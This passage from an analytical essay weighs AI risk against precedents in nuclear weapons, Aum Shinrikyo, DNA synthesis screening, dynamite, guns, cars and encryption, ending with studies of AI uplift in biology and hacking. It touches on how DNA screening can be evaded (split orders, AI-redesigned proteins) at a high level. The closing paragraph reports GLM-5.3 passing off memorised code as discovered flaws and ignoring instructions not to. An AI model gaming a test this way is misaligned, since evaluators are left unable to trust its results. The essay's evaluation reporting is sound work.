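Waltz replied, in their 1995 book, that none of the incidents had led to war. He argued that small arsenals are easier to look after than the American one, and that fear makes leaders careful. Sagan thought luck had played a large part. We can't tell from the record who was right. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of getting through all 77 years without one would still be 46%. India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons. It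 stayed small, as Waltz would have predicted, but Pakistani generals seem to have started it partly because they thought their bomb protected them, which is closer to what Sagan feared.

Neither Waltz nor Sagan was discussing private owners. Waltz's argument is much weaker for them, because some would be anonymous or impossible to deter. Sagan's argument gets stronger as the number of owners grows. If each owner had a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing a serious accident, nine owners would cause one about every 110,000 years, and eight billion would cause about 8,000 a year.

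### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how far a private group could get with money, scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. It had thousands of members and, by most estimates, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It wanted nuclear weapons, and in 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia partly to look for uranium, but it got no further. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the fullest account of the cult's chemical and biological weapons.

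Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, led by Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology, failed completely. In 1990 the cult brewed large amounts of what it hoped was botulinum toxin and sprayed it from vehicles around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building there, and neighbours complained about the smell. Genetic tests years later matched the bacteria to a strain that vets use as a vaccine, which lacks some of the genes that make anthrax deadly.

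Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It bought the ingredients for the nerve agent sarin through front companies, and Japanese law didn't forbid making sarin at the time. The factory it built to make tonnes of sarin never worked properly, but smaller batches killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. After a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, Aum destroyed most of its stock. It made the batch for the Tokyo subway attack in a hurry, so the sarin was impure. Members released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas.

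The cult killed people with the weapon whose ingredients it could buy and failed with the one for which it had the wrong strain. This fits the view that materials matter, but it is only one case, and other explanations also fit. Danzig and colleagues emphasize skills that people learn by doing. The cult's leader also ran it erratically, and the police left it alone for years because they were wary of interfering with a religious group.

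A capable AI could have told Endo that his anthrax was harmless, but in the 1990s he would still have had to find a dangerous strain in nature or in a laboratory. Today, an attacker might try to order the DNA instead.

### Germs and the DNA to make them

Rich countries license laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens. The United States began regulating transfers of these pathogens in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The anthrax letters of 2001 led Congress to regulate possession as well. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, and cleaning the postal buildings cost over $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Licensing would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since the FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, worked with anthrax at an army laboratory. Enforcement is also poor. The US Defense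 Department shipped live anthrax by mistake for years, and officials have discovered unlicensed laboratories only by accident, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

Inspectors can't account for pathogens the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium, because a thief can take a sample too small to weigh and grow it into any amount without leaving a noticeable gap in the original stock. Many pathogens also live in animals or soil, where nobody can lock them up.

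DNA synthesis weakened control further because it let people make a virus without having a sample. Scientists first built poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports that they spent $300,000 and that the same genetic material now costs under $1,000. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published the paper, but its writers work at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, and in 2009 five large suppliers founded a consortium to screen orders, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

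DNA suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. If something looks wrong, they can refuse the order and tell the police. IFP reports that its researchers and their partners compared over 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA, and an order gives some evidence of the buyer's intentions. Gene-length DNA is hard to make at home, and only about 200 companies sell it. China has 33% of them, the United States 25% and the European Union 11%.

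But many companies still screen badly or not at all. IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to its shared office, and nobody asked any questions. Screening mostly benefits people other than the supplier, and a company that screens carefully has costs that less careful competitors avoid. Those costs are falling. In one study that IFP cites, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 when an AI did most of the work, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. By comparison, a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210.

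### How complete screening has to be

A single careless supplier can defeat screening for everyone, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. IFP disagrees and compares screening to LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in cars so that police could trace them after a theft. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. Similarly, an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen risks arrest with every order.

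Who is right depends on what the attacker knows, and a simplified version of IFP's model makes this clear. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and *r* the chance that a buyer who has been caught gives up or goes to prison. A buyer who picks suppliers at random and otherwise keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

(1 − *ce*)/(1 − *ce*(1 − *r*))

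With *e* at 90% and *r* at 50%, which is an invented figure, the results are as follows.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that a persistent buyer succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

If nobody reports or pursues failed buyers, *r* is zero and every persistent buyer eventually succeeds. A buyer who can identify a supplier that doesn't screen also succeeds every time, as in ChinaTalk's case. IFP's own model also includes the chance that an attacker is too afraid to order. In that model, going from 10% to 20% coverage adds almost no protection, but protection improves quickly above 50 or 60%. IFP therefore aims for 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, with 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

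This kind of deterrence can work even on people who are willing to die, because an arrest before the attack means they have failed. But the comparison with cars is too reassuring, because halving car theft helps a city, while halving each attacker's chance of success still leaves a great deal of danger if one success could start a pandemic, especially when many people try.

### The rules in late 2026

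On 5 November 2026 the American government made its rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA much stricter, though the new rules take full effect only in October 2027. Anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Under the 2024 rules, suppliers only had to declare that they screened orders. A violation can now cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the changes but points out that private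 laboratories, companies and individuals remain free to buy from anyone.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that biosecurity experts found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about attackers who split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and that the rules don't cover synthesis machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part.

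The certification scheme may also reduce the uncertainty that IFP relies on. Researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker who learns this too can try the others. Requiring every supplier to screen orders would avoid this problem. Bills in both chambers of Congress would do so, though none has become law. Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and IDT among the supporters of the Senate version. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also asked for such a law, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

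Other governments are at a similar stage. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act includes duties to screen and report, and it covers synthesis machines (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). Britain has only published guidance, though ministers are considering a law (The Straits Times, *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*). Even without a treaty, American rules may influence suppliers abroad, because those suppliers want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects market access to influence them more than diplomacy does, and IFP knows of a German supplier that bought better screening software because it wanted American customers. This incentive is weaker for suppliers that sell mainly to their own region, and a third of all suppliers are in China.

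### Which harms need something physical

Model weights lack nearly everything that made uranium controllable. Copying them costs almost nothing, needs no factory and leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. The chips that run the models are more like uranium because few companies can make them, and export controls rely on this.

The nuclear precedent better supports controlling the materials an attacker would still need than restricting AI model weights. Where a material is rare and hard to make, controlling it can largely replace controls on AI. Even if everyone owned an AI that understood bomb design perfectly, private groups would still have no plutonium. But an AI that is good at engineering could help states build enrichment plants sooner.

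For pathogens, controlling materials can replace only part of what controls on AI might do. In the previous section's invented example of rare attackers, a missing material cut the success rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. On the figures above, screening at IFP's target would cut it by only a little more than half. Fear of arrest would help somewhat, as would better control of live samples, which IFP considers about as important as control of DNA. Attackers also face other obstacles, such as the need for practical skill, which Aum lacked, although AI may weaken that one. Together, these seem unlikely to cut the success rate a thousandfold soon, so vaccines and clean air would still have to provide much of the protection. IFP presents screening as a way to gain time for them.

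In October 2025, a study in *Science* showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed some of them. Software makers issued fixes before the study appeared, and limited experiments suggest that the redesigned proteins often lose their function. But screening against a list of known sequences will become less effective as AI gets better at designing new ones, and suppliers will have to judge what an unfamiliar sequence might do. In July 2026, American policy on risky research similarly moved from relying on lists of pathogens towards considering the results an experiment could have, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains.

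Nerve agents and explosives are harder still to control, because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses and millions of buyers. Controls on materials do nothing about hacking, fraud and propaganda, because an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, and there is usually no seller who could refuse to supply them. When an attack causes physical damage, such as the failure of a power station, the damage happens in equipment that the victim already owns.

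Benchtop synthesisers can also move the physical step into private hands, because they print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Owning one instead of ordering DNA by post is much like owning an AI instead of renting one. The new American rules require machines sold to federally funded researchers to refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised. This is a strong constraint only if the owner can't remove it. IFP says cryptography makes such locks possible even on machines without an internet connection, and that building them in now would be far easier than refitting thousands of machines later. It also says nobody works on the problem full-time.

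## What happened with dynamite, firearms, cars and encryption

Dynamite, guns, cars and strong encryption all reached the public, unlike enriched uranium, which stayed out of private hands because it is so hard to make. Billions of people have owned or used at least one of the four, and most of the societies that allowed this remained stable. Some put almost no limits on owners, while others required a licence, a number plate and insurance.

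### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It is nitroglycerin, a liquid that can explode if jolted, soaked into a powdery mineral that makes it safe to carry. In 1866 freight inspectors in San Francisco opened a leaking crate of the pure liquid, and the explosion killed 15 people, as Stubblefield recounts in *Dynamite* (2026). Several countries then banned nitroglycerin. Governments were slower to restrict dynamite, partly because it was much safer and because mines and railways wanted it.

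Britain regulated the making and sale of dynamite from 1875, according to The Conversation. Americans could buy it freely, and in Oregon it sold for 36 cents a pound, according to the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020). In 1903 the manager of a New York dynamite company asked for a law on who could buy explosives, because sellers were handing over whole cases without asking any questions.

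A stick of dynamite fits in a coat pocket, and anarchists used it against governments and employers. The bombing of Barcelona's opera house in 1893 killed 20 people and seriously injured 50, according to Overland. The deadliest anarchist attack, on Wall Street in 1920, killed 33.

Outside Russia, anarchists killed fewer people than the fear of them would suggest. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counted at least 160 deaths and about 500 injuries there between 1880 and 1914, or fewer than five deaths a year, including shootings and stabbings. In Russia, after the revolution of 1905, when the state had temporarily lost control, political killers murdered 4,000 people in two years, and one historian estimates that anarchists killed at least half of them. Russians had much the same weapons as everyone else, so the difference probably came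 from the breakdown of order.

Ordinary criminals used bombs too. In 99% Invisible's *The Infernal Machine*, Steven Johnson says that Owen Egan, New York's bomb expert, defused or examined more than 7,000 bombs in about 30 years. Stubblefield calls most of these bombings political. Johnson says only that "a number of them were political" and that gangs planted some of the bombs to extort money from shopkeepers. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, reports 216 bombings by anarchists and trade unionists across the United States between 1867 and 1934. Even if that count misses many, extortion and private quarrels probably account for most of Egan's 7,000.

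### What ended the bombings

According to Hammes's review of Cronin's book *Power to the People* (2020), regulating dynamite reduced bombings in Europe. The United States failed to regulate it, and bombings there continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them.

Jensen gives most of the credit to politics. In Italy after 1900, Giovanni Giolitti, first as interior minister and then as prime minister, let unions organise and strike, which gave angry workers a more promising option than violence. He also refused to pass special laws against anarchists, and he kept pictures of a man who had tried to kill the king out of most newspapers. Anarchist violence almost disappeared from Italian politics. Spain passed special laws in 1894 and 1896, tortured prisoners and crushed strikes, and the attacks continued. Anarchists tried to kill the Spanish king in 1905, 1906 and 1913, and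 killed a prime minister in 1912.

This comparison is good evidence against brutal repression but much weaker evidence against sales controls. The laws Jensen describes mostly punished incitement, membership of anarchist groups and the criminal use of explosives, and did little to restrict who could buy dynamite. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of sales controls. Britain had early controls on explosives, strong unions and the best detectives in Europe, and any of these could explain why its 1890s were quiet.

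Jensen ranks policing second. In the 1880s a suspect could give a false name and the police usually had no way to check it. By 1914 many forces had fingerprint files, exchanged descriptions across borders, and guarded heads of state professionally. Italy posted officers abroad to recruit informers among emigrants. In 1906 its police found three bombs beside a railway line the king was about to travel on.

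Policing also went wrong. In 1902 an informer shot at the king of Belgium with a revolver he had bought with money from an Italian police officer. In Barcelona, the authorities paid Joan Rull to find bombs that he had planted himself. Some of the successes depended on luck. In 1919 a New York postal clerk riding the subway home read about a parcel bomb and remembered 16 identical parcels that he had put aside because of a problem with the postage.

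The last wave of attacks faded in the mid-1920s as prosperity returned. Dictators had also crushed the anarchists in Russia, Italy and Spain, so peace in those countries came partly from very strong constraints on people. The United States eventually adopted a licensing system for explosives, under which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms told dealers and users to report every theft or loss.

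### How violent technologies spread

Cronin distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons and radar, from open ones. Governments and specialists control access to a closed technology. Anybody can buy an open one, change it and find new uses for it, including some its inventor would have hated.

In *Power to the People*, Cronin writes that attackers look for a weapon that is cheap, easy to get, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide. It helps if the weapon also works in many situations, combines well with other new technologies, has unexpected uses and has symbolic power. Dynamite met all these criteria. Copycat manufacturers soon sold as many as 125 varieties, and cheap newspapers spread word of each explosion. Cronin finds that attackers seldom use the newest technology and prefer to adapt something already common. If that holds for AI, the models to worry about are cheap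 ones that have been in wide use for a year.

Cronin's data include 1,291 bombings, the vast majority within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This pattern suggests that easy supply leads to attacks but can't prove it, because companies built explosives factories near mines and industrial cities, which also had the most bitter strikes.

Cronin's other main case is the Kalashnikov rifle, which began as a closed technology. The Soviet Union adopted it in 1948 and kept it from its allies until the mid-1950s, then exported it and let other countries build factories to make it. Rebels won 35% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. Cronin calls the rifle only one reason for the change. Decolonisation and the superpowers' habit of arming each other's enemies are other obvious reasons.

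In Law, Avant and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-14* (2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book, the historian Randall Law calls artificial intelligence one of the modern equivalents of dynamite. The political scientist Deborah Avant objects that almost every feature on Cronin's list also makes a technology useful to peaceful people. A low price, for example, helps miners as much as bombers. The list can therefore be used to predict which technologies will spread and be used for violence, but not to judge whether a given restriction would do more good than harm. Avant adds that states misuse technology too, and that rules written by officials who don't understand it can backfire.

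### Firearms

A gun lets one person kill dozens. Anders Breivik shot dead most of the 69 people who died on the Norwegian island of Utøya in 2011, and a gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 in 2017. Such massacres make up a small part of all gun deaths. About 46,700 people died from gunshots in the United States in 2023, and about 27,300 of those deaths were suicides.

The table combines ownership estimates for 2017 from the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, with approximate homicide rates from national statistics of the late 2010s.

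| Country | Civilian guns per 100 people | Gun homicides per 100,000 people a year | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 121 | 4.5 | Background checks on buyers from dealers; many states require no licence |
| Canada | 35 | 0.7 | Licence and safety course |
| Finland | 32 | 0.2 | Permit for each gun, with a stated reason |
| Switzerland | 28 | 0.2 | Permit for most guns; militia members can keep their rifles at home |
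| Japan | 0.3 | under 0.01 | Private handguns banned; strict tests for hunters |

Gun ownership alone does not explain these differences, because the United States has about five times as many gun homicides per gun as Switzerland. Gun laws can't be the whole explanation either, because the American rate of homicides committed without guns is about three times Switzerland's total homicide rate.

Researchers get better evidence from changes within one country. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles in 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, and bought back about 650,000 guns. Chapman, Alpers and Jones, in *Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia* (2016), counted 13 shootings that killed at least five victims in the 18 years before the reform and none in the 20 years after. Gun deaths also fell faster than before, but so did homicides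 and suicides by other means, so the study did not attribute the fall in gun deaths to the law. A massacre still happened in December 2025, when two attackers, one of whom held a gun licence, killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney.

The Israeli army provided a cleaner test in 2006, when it stopped many soldiers from taking their rifles home at weekends. Suicides among young soldiers fell by 40%, according to Lubin and colleagues (2010), and nearly all of the fall was at weekends. This is strong evidence that a small obstacle can prevent impulsive acts, but much weaker evidence that it would stop somebody who has planned a massacre for months.

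*The Science of Gun Policy*, by the American research institute RAND, grades the evidence on American gun laws and gives its highest grade to only a few findings. One is that laws requiring owners to lock guns away from children reduce suicides and accidents among young people. Another is that "stand your ground" laws, which remove the duty to retreat before shooting in self-defence, increase gun homicides. For many other laws, the studies are too few or too weak to show what effect, if any, the laws have.

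Guns also provide the closest thing to a test of whether arming a population deters attack. In 1997 the economists John Lott and David Mustard reported that violent crime fell in American states that made it easy to carry a hidden handgun. A National Research Council panel later found that the data could not show whether these laws raised or lowered violent crime. Donohue, Aneja and Weber, in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (2019), estimated that ten years after states adopted the laws, violent crime was 13 to 15% higher than it would have been without them. Deterrence may still stop some attacks, but there is little sign that it outweighs the extra opportunities for violence.

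### Cars

Motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 24 people for every 100 million miles driven in 1921. By 2023 the rate had fallen 95%, to 1.26. The number of deaths still tripled, from about 13,000 to 41,000 a year, because Americans drove nearly sixty times as far. In Britain the number of deaths fell, from about 7,300 in 1934, when there were 2.4 million vehicles, to about 1,600 in 2024, when there were over 41 million.

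Governments restricted car owners long before they restricted the cars themselves. Britain required drivers to have a licence from 1903 but didn't require a driving test until 1935. In 1930 it made drivers insure against injuring other people, as Massachusetts had done three years earlier. Insurers can charge dangerous drivers more, and victims get paid even if the driver is poor. Speed limits, drink-driving laws and police patrols dealt with how people drove.

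Car makers long blamed crashes on drivers. After Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked their designs, Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards, and new cars had to have seat belts from 1968. Charles Kahane of the American road safety agency estimated in 2015 that safety equipment had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, over half of them through seat belts.

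The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safer cars had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt protected took more risks and hit more pedestrians. Most later studies found that riskier driving cancels only part of the benefit. But Peltzman was right to distrust a simple before-and-after comparison. The American road death rate fell by 77% between 1921 and 1966, before the federal safety standards, and by another 77% between 1966 and 2023, so it fell slightly more slowly after the standards than before. Better roads, better hospitals and more experienced drivers were already saving lives, and nobody knows whether that progress would have continued without the new rules.

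Cars are a favourable case because almost no driver wants to crash. The driver is usually in the car, and a number plate makes it hard to escape blame. Licences and insurance work well on people like that, but they do little against a driver who wants to kill. In 2016 a man drove a rented lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Cities responded mainly with bollards and concrete blocks, which stop a lorry regardless of who is driving it.

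### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon of war and generally let companies export software only with keys of 40 bits or less. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key in eight days, using his institution's spare computing time.

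At home, the government wanted people to have strong encryption that the police could open. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip for telephones. The government would split each chip's secret key between two agencies, and officers with a warrant could get both halves. During a call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the chip to the police, with a 16-bit checksum to detect tampering. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze pointed out that 16 bits allow only 65,536 checksums. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then talk with strong encryption that the police could not open.

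Few people bought Clipper phones, and the plan failed. The export controls had become hard to defend by January 2000, when the government dropped most of them. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had spread abroad within months of its release in 1991, and his supporters later exported the source code legally, as a printed book. A George Washington University survey in 1999 found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were losing sales, online shops needed secure payments, and two federal courts had ruled that source code was a form of speech.

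The export controls on encryption did lasting harm to security. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys the controls had required, so an attacker could trick a modern browser into using one.

The police lost less to encryption than they had feared, at least for the first fifteen years. American courts authorised 3,576 wiretaps in 2013. State police encountered encryption in 41 of them and failed to get past it in nine, according to the courts' annual report. American violent crime roughly halved between 1993 and 2019 for largely unrelated reasons, so any harm from encryption was too small to reverse the trend.

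Encryption has become a bigger obstacle for police since phones and messaging apps began to use it by default. But the FBI overstated the problem when it said it couldn't open nearly 7,800 phones in a year. It later admitted a counting error, and the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Police have also found ways around encryption. French and Dutch officers hacked EncroChat, a phone network popular with drug gangs, which had led to over 6,500 arrests by 2023, according to Europol.

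Some costs are real. Ransomware gangs use strong encryption to lock their victims' files, and the analysis company Chainalysis estimated that they collected over $1 billion in 2023. Reports of child abuse material to the American clearinghouse fell from 36 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because Facebook had encrypted its private messages and could no longer scan them. (A new way of grouping duplicate reports explains some of the fall.)

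But building in access for the police can also do damage. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies, including systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. The officials then advised people to use encrypted apps.

Like an open-weight model, an encryption program is a file that anyone can copy and no government can recall, but the two have little else in common. Encryption mainly protects its owner. It can also hide a crime or lock a stolen file, but it cannot plan an attack.

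### The ceiling on what one owner can destroy

A bomb, a gun or a lorry does damage only where its owner takes it, and one person can transport only a limited amount. Explosives also have diminishing returns, because the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge. A thousand times as much dynamite reaches ten times as far and covers only a hundred times the area.

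The worst attacks by one person or a few people using everyday materials have killed hundreds. The truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people, and a man who started a fire with a carton of petrol on the underground in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003 killed 192. It would take about six million fires like Daegu's to reach Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, which is about 1.2 billion deaths.

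This ceiling makes imperfect defences good enough. In the earlier example of rare attackers, eight attacks succeed each year. If each killed as many people as the Daegu fire, they would kill about 1,500 people a year, slightly fewer than die on British roads. Police who stopped half of the attacks would halve the deaths. Insurers can cover drivers because no single crash can bankrupt them, and governments have time to learn from one disaster before the next. None of this holds for a pathogen, because it multiplies after release, so its damage doesn't depend on how much the attacker can carry. Software can also copy itself. In 1988 a program written by one student, Robert Morris, disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers on the internet.

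The limit on what an attacker could destroy was never quite as firm as it looks from these numbers. On 11 September 2001, nineteen men with small blades killed nearly 3,000 people by turning airliners into weapons. A limit on direct destruction also doesn't limit what frightened states may do in response. In 1914 a teenager with a pistol shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, and the governments of Europe responded with a war that killed millions, though historians disagree about whether the war would have come anyway.

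Sceptics can reply that people have long thought individuals were about to become able to do far more harm. In 1883 the New York Times described "random and seemingly capricious dynamite plots" being "contrived in all directions", according to the Star Tribune's *America has lived through an 'age of terror' before*. Writers of the time wrote about dynamite in apocalyptic language that Jensen compares to Oppenheimer's words about the atomic bomb, and the History News Network still calls it "the first widely available weapon of mass destruction". Yet daggers and pistols were often more practical and deadly than dynamite. Predictions about biology have been hard to score. The outcome of a 2017 bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker depends on where Covid came from. Rees bet that an act of bioterrorism or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties in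 a single event beginning by the end of 2020.

A run of false alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing the next one. Much of the fear of dynamite in the 1880s was about a worldwide conspiracy that did not exist. But people at the time could also have worked out that dynamite would not destroy a city, since they knew how much rock a stick could break. The same calculation would not be reassuring for an agent that spreads by itself. Past survival is also a biased sample, because nobody would be left to study a technology that had killed everyone.

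The false alarms also did harm. Bismarck in Germany and Francesco Crispi in Italy exploited the fear of anarchists to pass laws that they then used against socialist parties, although these parties did not support terrorism.

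## Experiments on how much AI adds to attack and defense

Whether the fear of privately owned AI is another false alarm depends partly on how much AI adds to what an attacker could do without it. Researchers have measured this for laboratory biology and, far more often, for hacking, because hacking can be tested cheaply and safely on isolated computers. In mid-2025, AI made little measurable difference to novices' laboratory work. By autumn 2026, an open-weight model could break into an up-to-date web browser for about $1,000.

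### Novices in a laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology only asked participants to plan or look things up, and that some had as few as 8 to 10 participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the extra filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests.

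Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They knew the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

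Four of the 77 AI users succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned beforehand. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. Partial progress suggests that AI helped a little. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, the completion rate was higher among AI users than among the others. In the cell-growing task, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI users finished about six days sooner.

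The AI gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences or ingredients for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. This fits Danzig's explanation of Aum Shinrikyo's failures, that some skills have to be learned by doing. Specialists and experienced forecasters had overestimated both the novices and the AI, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed.

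The trial's participants began with older models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the later weeks. Today's best open-weight models score higher than these on general tests, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and all the ingredients, whereas an attacker would have to obtain these despite any DNA screening. But a determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks.

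### How far open-weight models trail at hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight and closed models on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded amateurs to problems for experts, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

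AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it has few networks to test on. A long attempt on a network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either of the Claude models it resembled.

The American government's equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found a four-month lag in hacking, and a six-month lag in general ability. Epoch AI, by contrast, had found a wider gap in hacking than in general ability. These estimates evidently depend a good deal on which tasks the testers choose.

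A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability, because closed models improved suddenly in April 2026. Anthropic offered one of the new models, Mythos Preview, only to selected users because of its hacking skill. The difference shows on ExploitBench, a set of 41 past flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each model is given a flaw and its fix, and is scored on how far it gets towards a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. The scores for Z.ai's August model GLM-5.3 and for Mythos 5 come from Z.ai's own announcement, which eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

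| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | eWeek |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78% | eWeek |

CAISI and Z.ai may have set up the test differently, so small differences between their figures mean little. But Anthropic, which has no commercial reason to overstate a rival's ability, also found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted only complete exploits, and that GLM-5.3 built one in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. If the two models are about equal at building exploits, defenders had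 a head start of roughly four months, from April to August, before anyone could download a model with that ability.

GLM-5.3 is weaker at long attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

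Some scores for finding flaws are probably too high because models have seen the code before. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model relied partly on its memory of the original code. It often reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too.

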